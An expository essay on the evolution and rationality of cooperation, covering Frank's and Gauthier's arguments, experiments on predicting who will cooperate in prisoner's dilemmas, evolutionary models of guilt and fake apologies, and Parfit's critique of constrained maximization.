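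In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the two types behave identically. Let α be the weight an altruist puts on the other player's payoff. If the other player cooperates, she compares 4 + 4α from cooperating with 6 from defecting. If the other player defects, she compares 6α with 2 + 2α. Either way, she cooperates if α is above 0.5. So assortment can produce cooperation whichever type wins, though that cooperation may come from simple altruism.

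Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment combined with hidden preferences explains human morality. Genetic differences between human groups are comparable to those between groups of other primates, although cultural differences are larger, and people feel moral obligations to strangers as well as relatives. Assortment also gives cooperators no advantage if they compete mainly with each other. If people in a cooperative village compete only among themselves for land, each gains from helpful neighbors but loses as much from prosperous rivals. Finally, humans are unusually good at working out what others want, so it is odd to assume that their preferences are hidden. Akdeniz and colleagues mention Frank's work as an alternative explanation.

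### Where the predictions differ

A homo moralis with κ at 0.75 who knows for certain that the other player will defect values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2, so she cooperates and gets 0. None of the other theories predicts this. A constrained maximizer would defect, one of Frank's cooperators would look for another partner, and someone relying on retaliation would already be retaliating.

The last round of a repeated game shows whether people are honest out of calculation or conscience. Binmore expects experienced players to defect then because they have no reputation left to protect, while constrained maximizers and people prone to guilt may still cooperate. Some of the workers still put in extra effort in the final round, which fits Frank's and Gauthier's accounts better, but more of them stopped, which fits Binmore's.

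Delton and colleagues disagree with Frank about which strangers people will treat well. They predict that people will be more generous to a stranger when there are signs they will meet him again, such as a local accent or a marriage into the group. An honest face should matter less, and a foreigner passing through should get less generosity however trustworthy he looks. Frank would expect the foreigner's apparent character to count even if he is leaving tomorrow. If Alger and Weibull are right, cooperation should instead be strongest among relatives and in close communities.

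Frank's and Gauthier's mechanism works only if people can judge a stranger's character better than chance, whereas the rival explanations don't depend on this ability. If people have it, Binmore's objection is much weaker, although repetition may still explain a good deal of honesty. Good judges of character would also create assortment among unrelated people by choosing partners like themselves, and assortment would be complete (σ = 1) if they never misjudged anyone.

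## Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank's and Gauthier's arguments both require people to be translucent. Researchers usually test this by letting strangers talk and then asking them to predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. On average, people predict better than chance, but probably not well enough to support Gauthier's argument at the standard payoffs.

### Thirty minutes of conversation

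Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known test in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes its design. Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked for 30 minutes in groups of three, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. They also predicted what each partner would do. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0.

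Players cooperated 74 percent of the time. The 198 predictions turned out as follows:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted cooperation** | 130 | 31 | 81% |
| **Predicted defection** | 16 | 21 | 57% |

The predictions of defection are the most impressive. More than half were right, while random guesses would have been right about 26 percent of the time, since that was the share of choices that were defections. But players rarely predicted defection, and they wrongly trusted 31 of the 52 partners who defected, so they caught only 40 percent. In Frank's model, if faking lowers nobody's payoff, people have to catch mimics more than half the time to stop them from spreading.

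Overall, 76 percent of the predictions were correct. Someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been correct 74 percent of the time. At the standard payoffs, a cooperator who met partners at random from this group would average 2.95, and one who dealt only with people she expected to cooperate would average 3.23. Judging character would therefore be worthwhile only if the effort took less than about 0.3 off her payoff.

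### Five more experiments

Jeannette Brosig reported a successful replication in 2002, and Lawrence Reed and colleagues reported another in 2012, using the standard payoffs in dollars. Sparks and colleagues then ran three more experiments and combined all six in a meta-analysis.

They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that the player predicts it from someone who will defect. An odds ratio of 1 means that predictions are no better than chance.

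| | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brosig** | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| **Sparks and colleagues, study 1** | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| **Study 2** | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| **Study 3** | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
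| **All six experiments combined** | | | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

An odds ratio of 2.19 means that if people trust 80 percent of those who will cooperate (odds of 4 to 1), they also trust about 65 percent of those who will defect (odds of 4 divided by 2.19, or about 1.8 to 1).

Study 1 found no ability to predict who would cooperate. Sparks and colleagues had planned it as a pilot for an extension of the 1993 experiment, and when it failed, they designed study 2 to follow that experiment more closely. They suggest that the larger groups in study 1 may have made it harder for players to get to know each other. In study 3, which had the highest odds ratio, players' choices became public afterwards, so players had their reputations to consider. Without study 3, the combined odds ratio falls to 1.99. The results differ by more than chance would explain, so the combined odds ratio is an average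 over several situations rather than a measure of one fixed skill.

The meta-analysis leaves out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them and were always right, so including these players would have made people look better at predicting who would cooperate.

### A game nobody expected

Players in these six experiments knew about the game before they talked. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) recruited 105 students for a study of small talk and had them chat for 10 minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were one and a half times the standard ones, and each correct prediction earned a dollar.

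The students cooperated 66 percent of the time. They correctly predicted 109 of their partners' 206 choices toward them, and chance alone would have produced about 108. More than 90 percent of students treated both partners the same way, so there was a stable tendency that partners could have detected. But students seem to have expected their partners to choose as they did, because 87 percent of their predictions matched their own choice toward that partner.

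People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand performed at chance. Those who learned of it afterwards got 228 of 409 predictions right, against an expected 210, a difference just short of statistical significance. Two viewers of the same conversation did not tend to agree with each other, though they should have if there had been obvious signs of who would cooperate.

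Manson and colleagues also looked for four gestures: crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face. David DeSteno, Frank and others had found in 2012 that strangers who made more of these gestures shared less in a later game, and that people expected less generosity from a robot programmed to make them. In the small-talk experiment, the gestures did not predict who would defect or whom people expected to defect. After controlling for people's own choices, the analysis found that they expected somewhat more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire. This was one modest result among many tests, but it fits Collins's worry about psychopaths who seem trustworthy.

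Small talk sometimes helps people predict who will cooperate. DeSteno's players did not expect a game either, and they predicted each other's behavior better after talking face to face than after chatting online. In a 1997 Japanese experiment, people predicted accurately after a conversation on a neutral topic, but only if they scored high on general trust.

### What promises add

Announcing the game gives defectors a reason to pretend, which should make them harder to spot. Sparks and colleagues regard announcing it as the fairer test, because real cheats have the same reason to pretend and because people often negotiate cooperation openly. If pretending does make defectors harder to spot, it is puzzling that people did worse at spotting them when the game had not been announced.

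The announcement also lets players discuss their plans, which Manson and colleagues argue changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting liars. Someone who intends to cheat may hesitate to promise or may promise unconvincingly. In Reed's experiment, for example, people who showed contempt while promising were less likely to cooperate than those who smiled. During small talk, people have no such intention yet, so others can detect only their general character. Gauthier's argument depends on general character, because a disposition exists before any particular deal is offered.

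Promises can make choices predictable without revealing any difference in character. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. Suppose three such people all promise to cooperate and sound sincere, so they all expect cooperation and cooperate. In a second group of three conditional cooperators, someone hesitates, so they all expect defection and defect. All six people predict correctly, although they have the same disposition.

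Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, argue that conditional cooperation makes people's choices predictable in these experiments. Their title refers to a thought experiment in biology about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. Such carriers could find each other and avoid being exploited. Fehr and Fischbacher found that players who could exchange promises face to face predicted each other better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. If earnings determine which type spreads, selection would favor the selfish players.

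Frank's reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), restates a rule that makes this finding important for his own theory. He holds that economists may explain behavior by assuming unselfish tastes, but only if they can plausibly show that those tastes don't hamper people in competition for resources.

Choosing partners should help a cooperator more than only predicting what those partners will do, because she can then walk away from someone she distrusts. But *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports the unexpected finding that players rejected would-be cooperators more often than would-be defectors. A cooperator who judged partners this way would do worse than one who chose them at random.

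### Do people know their friends better?

Thirty minutes is a short acquaintance, and the person Frank's readers would trust with a lost envelope is usually a close friend.

*Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily* (Vernarelli, 2016) tested this with 30 members of a college sorority. Each received ten one-dollar bills and decided in private how many to leave for an anonymous student outside the sorority. The members then stood up one at a time while the others wrote down how much they thought each had given. They could predict each other's generosity, and were more accurate about those they were closer to.

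Earlier evidence was divided. Vernarelli describes a 2009 study by Pradel and colleagues in which German schoolchildren in six classes predicted their classmates' generosity better than chance. They were more accurate about friends and children they disliked, and no better than chance about those they had no opinion about. But when Simpson and colleagues asked people in 2014 to bring a friend to the laboratory, the participants predicted other people's choices no better than chance. They relied heavily on what they would have done themselves, much as the students did after small talk.

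If people can recognize generosity and prefer generous friends, generous people should cluster together, which would create the assortment that helps cooperators spread. Pradel found this pattern among the schoolchildren, but Vernarelli did not find it in the sorority, nor did Simpson in three studies. People may choose friends for other reasons. These studies also measured giving to strangers, and a person can be generous without reliably keeping promises.

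### Is this accurate enough for Gauthier?

Gauthier's condition at the standard payoffs is *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of constrained maximizers, *p* is the chance that one recognizes another, and *q* is the chance that she mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one. An odds ratio doesn't give *p*/*q* directly, but it limits how high it can be. If the odds ratio is *O*, then

*p*/*q* = *O* − *p*(*O* − 1).

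The ratio *p*/*q* can therefore never exceed *O*. It falls as people trust more of the others, and it gets close to *O* only if they recognize hardly anyone as constrained.

Using the experiments this way requires several assumptions:

- People who cooperated in the experiments were constrained maximizers, and people who defected were straightforward maximizers.
- Both types judge others equally well, and each person judges independently.
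- Everyone has to play. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she trusts and defects on the rest.
- The odds ratio stays the same if people become more cautious or the share of cooperators changes.

The table gives *p*/*q* for the combined odds ratio and for the top of its confidence interval.

| Chance of recognizing a constrained maximizer (*p*) | *p*/*q* if the odds ratio is 2.19 | *p*/*q* if the odds ratio is 3.57 | Constrained share needed if the odds ratio is 3.57 |
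|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 | 3.05 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.59 | 2.28 | 78% |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.51 | No share is enough |

Constraint always requires *p*/*q* to be above 2. At the combined odds ratio, this happens only if constrained maximizers are so cautious that they recognize fewer than about 16 percent of their own kind, and even then constraint requires almost everyone to be constrained already. Without study 3, the odds ratio is below 2, so *p*/*q* stays below 2 however cautious they are.

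The original 1993 results also fail to meet the condition, although they are among the best. Players trusted 89 percent of the cooperators and 60 percent of the defectors, so *p*/*q* was about 1.5. With 74 percent of the population constrained, a constrained maximizer would average 3.0 and a straightforward one 3.8. Much warier players with the same odds ratio could have met the condition, but only by turning away many people who would have cooperated.

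The assumed payoffs matter a great deal. If cooperating still lowered your payoff by 2 but raised the other player's by 20 instead of 4, the condition would be *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(9*r*). When half the population is constrained, the ratio must then exceed only 1.22, which people who recognize 80 percent of constrained maximizers just manage at the combined odds ratio. So ordinary judgments of character could support a disposition to do small favors that help others greatly, but they are too poor to support trust in deals where cheating brings a large gain and honesty brings each side only a modest one.

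The most doubtful assumption is that the players who cooperated were constrained maximizers and those who defected were not. Some players probably cooperated out of habit or because they felt watched, and a constrained maximizer who distrusted her partner would have defected. The experiments measure how well people predict choices. People might be better or worse at judging dispositions, and the small-talk results suggest they are worse.

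### Trusting people who do not calculate

People might judge others by how they make decisions rather than by reading their faces. Someone who keeps a promise without first checking what she could gain by breaking it seems safer than someone who checks and then keeps it.

This preference can make sense. Suppose a lender gains 2 whenever a borrower repays, but on one loan in ten the temptation is large enough that a calculating borrower would default, costing the lender 20. Lending to the calculating borrower loses an average of 0.2 per loan, while lending to someone who never considers defaulting gains 2 every time. The two borrowers behave identically on nine loans in ten, so the lender can learn more from seeing that a borrower didn't check whether defaulting would pay than from seeing another loan repaid.

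Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested the idea in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). In their first experiment, participants decided whether to pay to help someone and could check the exact cost first. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to them. In some cases, that person could see whether the participant had checked the cost, and in others only whether the participant had helped. The second experiment used how long participants spent considering the cost instead of whether they checked it.

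In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. People who helped without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and they also returned more of the money. Helping without calculating was therefore informative about trustworthiness, even though some people evidently did it because they were being observed. This is a difficulty for Gauthier, because his constrained maximizer works out whether cooperation beats mutual defection before she cooperates, and a partner who could see her calculating might prefer someone who didn't.

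In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett studied a different sign, how someone responds to moral dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Across five studies, participants preferred people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several, rated them as more moral and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in economic games. People who would sacrifice the man seemed more trustworthy if they found the choice difficult than if they found it easy.

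A later experiment by Everett and colleagues, with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries, found something similar for political leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. People trusted leaders less if they endorsed harming some people to save more, but trusted them more if they wanted to help everyone equally, regardless of nationality. People therefore distrust a willingness to use someone as a means to good outcomes, but not all concern for such outcomes.

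Valerio Capraro and colleagues checked in 2018 whether this trust was justified. They used a version of the dilemma in which a trapdoor drops the man onto the tracks, and measured how much money people gave away and how much they returned when trusted. The people who refused to sacrifice the man were no more generous or trustworthy than those who would sacrifice him, although other participants again expected them to be.

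People who help without checking how much they could lose risk a real loss, while anyone can say that they wouldn't push the man. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a model in which contributing to a group project is informative because it requires a sacrifice. Patient people are more willing both to contribute and to repay trust later, so observers can use contributions to judge whom to trust. This holds however much the project benefits the group, so observers may demand a sacrifice that shows loyalty but helps nobody, even from people who claim a legitimate excuse.

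## Can guilt survive among people who fake it?

Strangers judge each other's character too poorly for an honest person to rely on those judgments for protection in a single high-stakes deal. Guilt might still benefit people in longer relationships, where a wrongdoer has time to make amends. But guilt is unpleasant, it leads people to punish themselves, and others can pretend to feel it. Researchers have used evolutionary models to work out when its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

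### Before a wrong and after it

O’Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, treats preventing wrongs and repairing them as separate benefits of guilt that arise in different conditions.

Anticipated guilt helps the person who feels it when others return favors or punish cheats. A hunter who would feel guilty about keeping all his meat shares it, and others share with him later. Guilt can also help in joint projects. In O'Connor's example, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter gets 2 by catching hares, and one who hunts a stag alone gets 0. A hunter whose partner hunts the stag does best by joining in, so guilt only has to outweigh a passing temptation such as laziness. But if the partner is unreliable, guilt can leave the hunter with 0 instead of 2. Guilt can therefore help maintain cooperation but is a poor way to start it.

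Guilt after the event is harder to explain, because the harm is already done. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem have pressed this problem. According to Kurth's *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, they point out that people prone to guilt are also more prone to depression and self-loathing, and that showing guilt would hardly help someone whose neighbors ignored or exploited it. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) considers whether guilt might be bad for the person who feels it and good only for the group.

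Apologies may benefit the individual by rescuing good relationships from accidents. Suppose two people play the standard prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds on average, and both use GRIM, a strategy that never forgives a defection. If each has a 1 percent chance of defecting by accident in any round, nearly three in ten such relationships will suffer an accident and never return to cooperation.

### A model with fake apologies

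Rosenstock and O’Connor built a model of this situation with five strategies:

- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect.
- Grim players use GRIM.
- Guilt-prone players also use GRIM, but they apologize if they defect by accident and forgive a partner who apologizes.
- Fakers defect in every round and apologize every time.

Guilt can protect apologies from fakers in two ways. It may make a sincere apology more convincing than a fake one, or it may lead people to take on a burden to make amends. O'Connor illustrates the second with Bob, who earns one cupcake a day at a cupcake factory and steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory to show his remorse. The cleaning is worth the effort if he wants to keep his job for years, but not if he plans to steal another cupcake tomorrow.

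The standard payoffs show how the two protections combine. Suppose a relationship has *N* more rounds to run on average, an apology costs *c*, and a fake one works with probability *p*. In each round that his partner trusts him, a faker gets 6 instead of 4, a gain of 2. He then has to pay for another apology. If it fails, he gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Ignoring accidents, and assuming that a partner who sees through one apology never trusts him again, faking is a losing strategy among guilt-prone players when

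*c* + 2*N*(1 − *p*) > 2.

The table shows how much an apology has to cost to keep fakers out.

| Chance that a fake apology works | 5 rounds on average | 10 rounds on average | 20 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2 | More than 2 | More than 2 |
| 95% | More than 1.6 | More than 1.1 | More than 0.1 |
| 90% | More than 1.2 | More than 0.2 | No cost needed |
| 70% | No cost needed | No cost needed | No cost needed |

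People don't have to be good at spotting insincerity for guilt to survive. In a relationship of 20 rounds, seeing through one fake apology in ten is enough, because a faker who is caught loses the whole relationship. Someone who defected by accident can expect forgiveness to be worth 2 in each of 19 more rounds, or 38 in all, so he would give up far more to be forgiven than a faker would.

Rosenstock and O'Connor's full model, which includes accidents, has the same pattern. Guilt is more stable when relationships last longer, when faking fails more often and, if faking usually succeeds, when apologizing requires some sacrifice. Fakers never take over permanently either, because once they have driven out the people who forgive, defectors who don't apologize do better than they do.

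But guilt is not the only stable outcome. A population of defectors is always stable. A population of grim players, who never forgive, is also stable if apologizing lowers a player's payoff at all, because apologizing to them gains nothing. To see how likely guilt was to take over a population, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations with cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers, who interacted for 20 rounds on average. The populations ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting.

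In this version of the game, a player who cheated a cooperator gained 1. When fake apologies worked 95 percent of the time, guilt was most likely to evolve if apologizing reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When they worked 90 percent of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. When they worked less often than that, any reduction made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened sincere people without doing much to deter fakers. Guilt did better if fakers lost more by apologizing than sincere people did, as they would if victims demanded more from someone who seemed insincere.

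In the model, guilt-prone players both apologize and forgive, and the benefit depends on doing both. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how the two habits became linked. In a population where nobody forgives, the first person to apologize gains nothing.

### Guilt that depends on the partner

In 2017, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues modeled guilt itself as well as the behavior it causes. Each agent counts its own wrongs. When the count reaches the agent's guilt threshold, the agent feels guilty, suffers a loss, and may change its behavior. An agent with a threshold of zero feels guilty after a single defection, while one with an infinite threshold never feels guilty. Cooperation evolved only if agents restricted their guilt to partners who felt guilty too.

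Finding out what a partner feels takes effort, so *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) lowers the payoff of agents that check. Its model has six competing strategies. "Social" agents check whether their partner feels guilty, and "non-social" agents don't.

| Strategy | When it feels guilty | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfeeling cooperator** | Never | Always cooperates |
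| **Unfeeling defector** | Never | Always defects |
| **Non-social, unreformed** | After defecting | Keeps defecting |
| **Non-social, reformed** | After defecting | Defects once, then cooperates |
| **Social, unreformed** | After defecting, if its partner feels guilty too | Keeps defecting |
| **Social, reformed** | After defecting, if its partner feels guilty too | Defects until it feels guilty, then cooperates |

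Suppose that guilt costs 3 and checking costs 0.5. A social agent checks a guilty partner once but has to keep checking an unfeeling one in every round. Over ten rounds of the standard game, the agent named on the left gets:

| | Meets unfeeling defector | Meets non-social, reformed | Meets social, reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfeeling defector** | 20 | 56 | 20 |
| **Non-social, reformed** | −1 | 35 | 35 |
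| **Social, reformed** | 15 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

The non-social agent feels guilty after defecting in the first round, even though its partner defected too. It cooperates for the next nine rounds, and the defector earns a payoff of 6 in each. The social agent sees that the defector feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting too and loses only the payoff deducted for checking.

This leads to a cycle. Among social agents, a non-social one does slightly better because it doesn't lose any payoff by checking, so non-social guilt spreads. Defectors then exploit the non-social agents and take over. With these numbers, social agents do better than defectors only once they make up about a quarter of the population. In a small population this can happen by chance, and social agents can then replace the defectors. When any agent could meet any other, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that social guilt could evolve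 if the payoff lost by checking was small enough, but non-social guilt did not evolve.

Guilt also has to hurt enough to change behavior. An unreformed social agent feels real guilt, so other social agents cooperate with it, but it keeps defecting. At the standard payoffs, it gains 2 each time it defects, so defecting is worthwhile unless guilt and checking together reduce its payoff by more than 2. Very painful guilt is also a handicap, because even reformed agents suffer it once. In the simulations where everyone could meet, cooperation peaked when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by about as much as cooperating did.

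The result changes when similar agents cluster together. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, where each agent played only with its four neighbors and copied successful ones. Other simulations used a network of 1,000 agents in which a few had very many contacts. Copying neighbors puts similar agents next to each other, so most of the guilty agents inside a cluster never meet a defector.

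Whether a cluster grows or shrinks at its edge depends on how productive cooperation is. A non-social, reformed agent with three neighbors like itself and one defecting neighbor gets 3 × 35 − 1, or 104. That defector, whose other three neighbors also defect, gets 56 + 3 × 20, or 116, so the cluster shrinks. If cooperating gave the partner 8 instead of 4, the reformed agent would get 212 and the defector 152, and the cluster would grow. In the simulations, non-social guilt did best on the network with highly connected agents, when cooperating gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up.

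Clusters also protect cooperators who feel no guilt. When cooperation was that productive, these cooperators dominated the grid over a wide range of costs, so guilt was often unnecessary. The model has no agent that pretends to feel guilty, because any agent that gives up some payoff to check its partner learns the truth. The model shows why guilt should depend on how the partner feels, but responding to a partner's guilt also gives the partner a reason to fake it.

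### A single deal gives guilt less protection

Both models rely on repeated dealings. Frank's theory also has to work when two people deal with each other only once, where the results are worse for guilt. Manson and colleagues, citing Fehr and Fischbacher's *Altruists with Green Beards*, write that guilt cannot stop unconditional defectors from invading, even when combined with accurate prediction.

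Under the standard payoffs, people who fake guilt can earn more than people who feel it. If the guilt of defecting on a cooperator is equivalent to losing 3, two guilt-prone people can cooperate as long as each is at least two thirds sure that the other will. But selection depends only on material payoffs, and a defector who feels no guilt gets the full 6 whenever someone trusts him. In Frank's 1993 experiment, players trusted 60 percent of the people who went on to defect. A rare defector who was trusted that often would average 4.4, while guilt-prone people who cooperate with each other get at most 4. There are no later rounds in which the victims could withdraw their trust.

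Making guilt harder to fake may work only temporarily, because selection also favors easier ways of faking it. Manson and colleagues allow that the resulting contest between deceivers and skeptics could still leave a population in which people often cooperate and rarely exploit each other.

*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank by arguing that one emotion causes both the visible sign and the cooperative behavior. A mutation that removed the behavior by removing the emotion would then remove the sign too. This makes mimicry harder, but it doesn't rule out producing the sign another way, such as by acting. The argument is also harder to apply to guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor treat guilt as partly fakeable because, unlike some other emotions, it has no standard facial expression or posture.

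### Promises, broken promises and apologies

Experiments suggest that guilt influences how people treat each other. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au made some players feel guilty during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Cimpeanu and colleagues, this increased cooperation among players who had previously been uncooperative. Because the experimenters induced the guilt, the result is better evidence that guilt changes behavior than a correlation would be.

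In Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg's theory of guilt aversion, people feel guilty about giving others less than those others expected, so a promise could strengthen guilt by raising expectations. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 40 percent chance of repayment, and so expects 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. A borrower whose guilt equals the lender's disappointment would lose 1.6 by defaulting and gain 2, so he defaults. If he promises to repay and this raises the lender's estimate to 80 percent, his guilt from defaulting would be 3.2, so he repays.

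In several experiments, including Charness and Dufwenberg's from 2006, unenforceable promises increased cooperation. These results don't prove that guilt about disappointing others is the cause, since people may dislike breaking their word whatever others expect.

In *Predictable and predictive emotions*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) studied what happens after someone breaks a promise. They put 458 people into anonymous pairs of an investor and a trustee. The trustee first promised to return some amount between $0 and $20. The investor could then keep $5, leaving the trustee with nothing, or give up the $5 so that the trustee received $20 and decided how much to return.

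Of the 229 investors, 191 trusted their partner, and 18.8 percent of those partners returned less than they had promised. Everyone then rated their emotions on a five-point scale. On average, partners who returned $10 less than they had promised rated their guilt about 1.4 points higher than those who returned exactly what they had promised.

The experimenters then announced a second game with the same partner and let trustees send a message first. For a given shortfall, each extra point of guilt multiplied the odds that a trustee would apologize by about 3.6. An apology in turn multiplied the odds that an investor would trust again by about 14, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to about 140. Sending any message also helped, and the analysis does not separate the effect of apologizing from that of writing something.

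Guilt did not predict how much trustees returned in the second game. This is a problem for the idea that guilt makes an apology trustworthy, because in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model guilty people go back to cooperating. But few trustees had broken a promise, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The trustees also knew the second game was the last, so it was a poor test of whether guilt repairs long relationships. Since the messages were typed and anonymous, investors could not look for signs of guilt in a trustee's face or voice, and an apology took only a few words.

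### Is guilt a distinct evolved emotion?

Ramsey and Deem think guilt evolved with the help of empathy. Seeing a guilty person suffer distresses other people, and they can relieve their own distress by forgiving the person or letting them back into the group. Ramsey and Deem cite experiments in which mock jurors gave lighter sentences to defendants who showed remorse.

Kurth objects that this account could apply equally well to shame. In the mock-jury studies, remorse included downcast eyes, a trembling voice and sobbing, which he thinks look more like shame than guilt. He also argues that the evidence for a sharp difference between the emotions relies too heavily on one questionnaire, whose questions tend to link guilt with helpful responses and shame with harmful ones. Other studies find much more overlap between the two.

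Kurth's second objection starts from his argument that shame evolved before guilt, from the submissive displays animals use to avoid attack. If shame and empathy already helped wrongdoers return to the group, it is unclear why natural selection would have produced a second painful emotion to do much the same thing.

Kurth suggests that people instead learn to feel guilt. In small communities, gossip and scolding could restrain occasional wrongdoers. As societies grew and these methods became less effective, guilt gave people another reason to make amends. He points out that guilt has no clear precursor in other primates and that some small societies have no word for it. The missing word is weak evidence, because people can have a feeling they don't name. The lack of a precursor is a better argument, although it also fits the view that guilt evolved late.

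Both accounts suggest why anyone would forgive the first people to show guilt, which Rosenstock and O'Connor's model takes for granted. Ramsey and Deem hold that empathy already inclined people to forgive, while Kurth holds that people were already used to forgiving those who showed shame. The model doesn't require guilt to be innate, since successful habits can also spread by teaching and imitation. But if Kurth is right, guilt and the promises it can guarantee will vary with what a society teaches.

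## Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

People can be prone to guilt whether or not they think they should be, but Gauthier was writing for people who ask what they have reason to do. On his view, the borrower in the lending example acts rationally when she repays a loan she got by being visibly trustworthy, even though she would get 6 instead of 4 by keeping the money. Many of his critics accept that her disposition is useful but deny that this makes repaying rational.

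The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, starts from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Gauthier applies that test to dispositions, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that passes. Both views imply that a borrower should become trustworthy if lenders would otherwise recognize that she was untrustworthy. They disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she repays. Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

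### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This is sensible, because nobody gains by threatening someone they can see will ignore them. But in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller says he will set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut.

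Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. This implies that the castaway should refuse to hand over the coconut even though he will die, which Gauthier at first accepted. He later added that you must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. The castaway no longer has reason to believe this, so he can give up the coconut.

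Parfit then supposes that the castaway would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so Gauthier's revised principle again implies that he should die rather than give up a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the castaway will soon be free if he gives in. Even Gauthier would have to agree that he should now try to lose the disposition. If it would be irrational to keep it, Parfit argues, it can't still be rational to act on it.

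Gauthier could avoid these results by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you have reason to believe that it is making your life go better now. It would then be rational for the castaway to hand over the coconut, but also for the borrower to keep the money. Her trustworthiness helped her while the lender was deciding, but now it reduces her payoff from 6 to 4. Unless she is negotiating another deal at the same time, she would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to default. This version has a sensible result in the bomb case, but it no longer supports keeping promises, as Gauthier intended his theory to do.

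Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person is unable to break her word, and that it can't be rational to do the impossible. Parfit answers that if the castaway can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, he is still acting irrationally. The strength of his disposition may excuse him from some criticism, but it doesn't give him a reason to die.

### The drug and the robber

Parfit's other main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and has no reason to stay. Until the drug wears off, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

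Gauthier replied that these acts are useful, because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing. They still come from a disposition that is useful at that moment. Gauthier's view therefore implies that they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

The example does less damage to the case for keeping promises than it seems to. The robber leaves because of the drug, and would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned. But the lender made the loan because he expected the borrower to repay. Gauthier could say that a useful disposition justifies an act only if the benefit came from other people expecting that act. This would rule out burning the manuscripts but still allow repaying the loan. It would not help him with the bomb, because the castaway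 was safe only as long as others expected him to ignore threats.

### A theory that recommends its rival

Gauthier's early argument for his view started from the self-interest theory. Someone who accepts that theory will do better if she switches to Gauthier's view, so according to the theory she should switch. Gauthier concluded that his view was true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories contradict each other. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations don't support his view.

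Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers a similar dilemma of Parfit's. He points out that the same choice is rational under straightforward and constrained maximization when only the agent's choice can vary. If choosing a disposition is such a choice, straightforward maximization could be right about it even if constrained maximization is the correct theory overall. This answer depends on the assumption that other people's dispositions are fixed, which Franssen rejected for two rational people who are each choosing a disposition.

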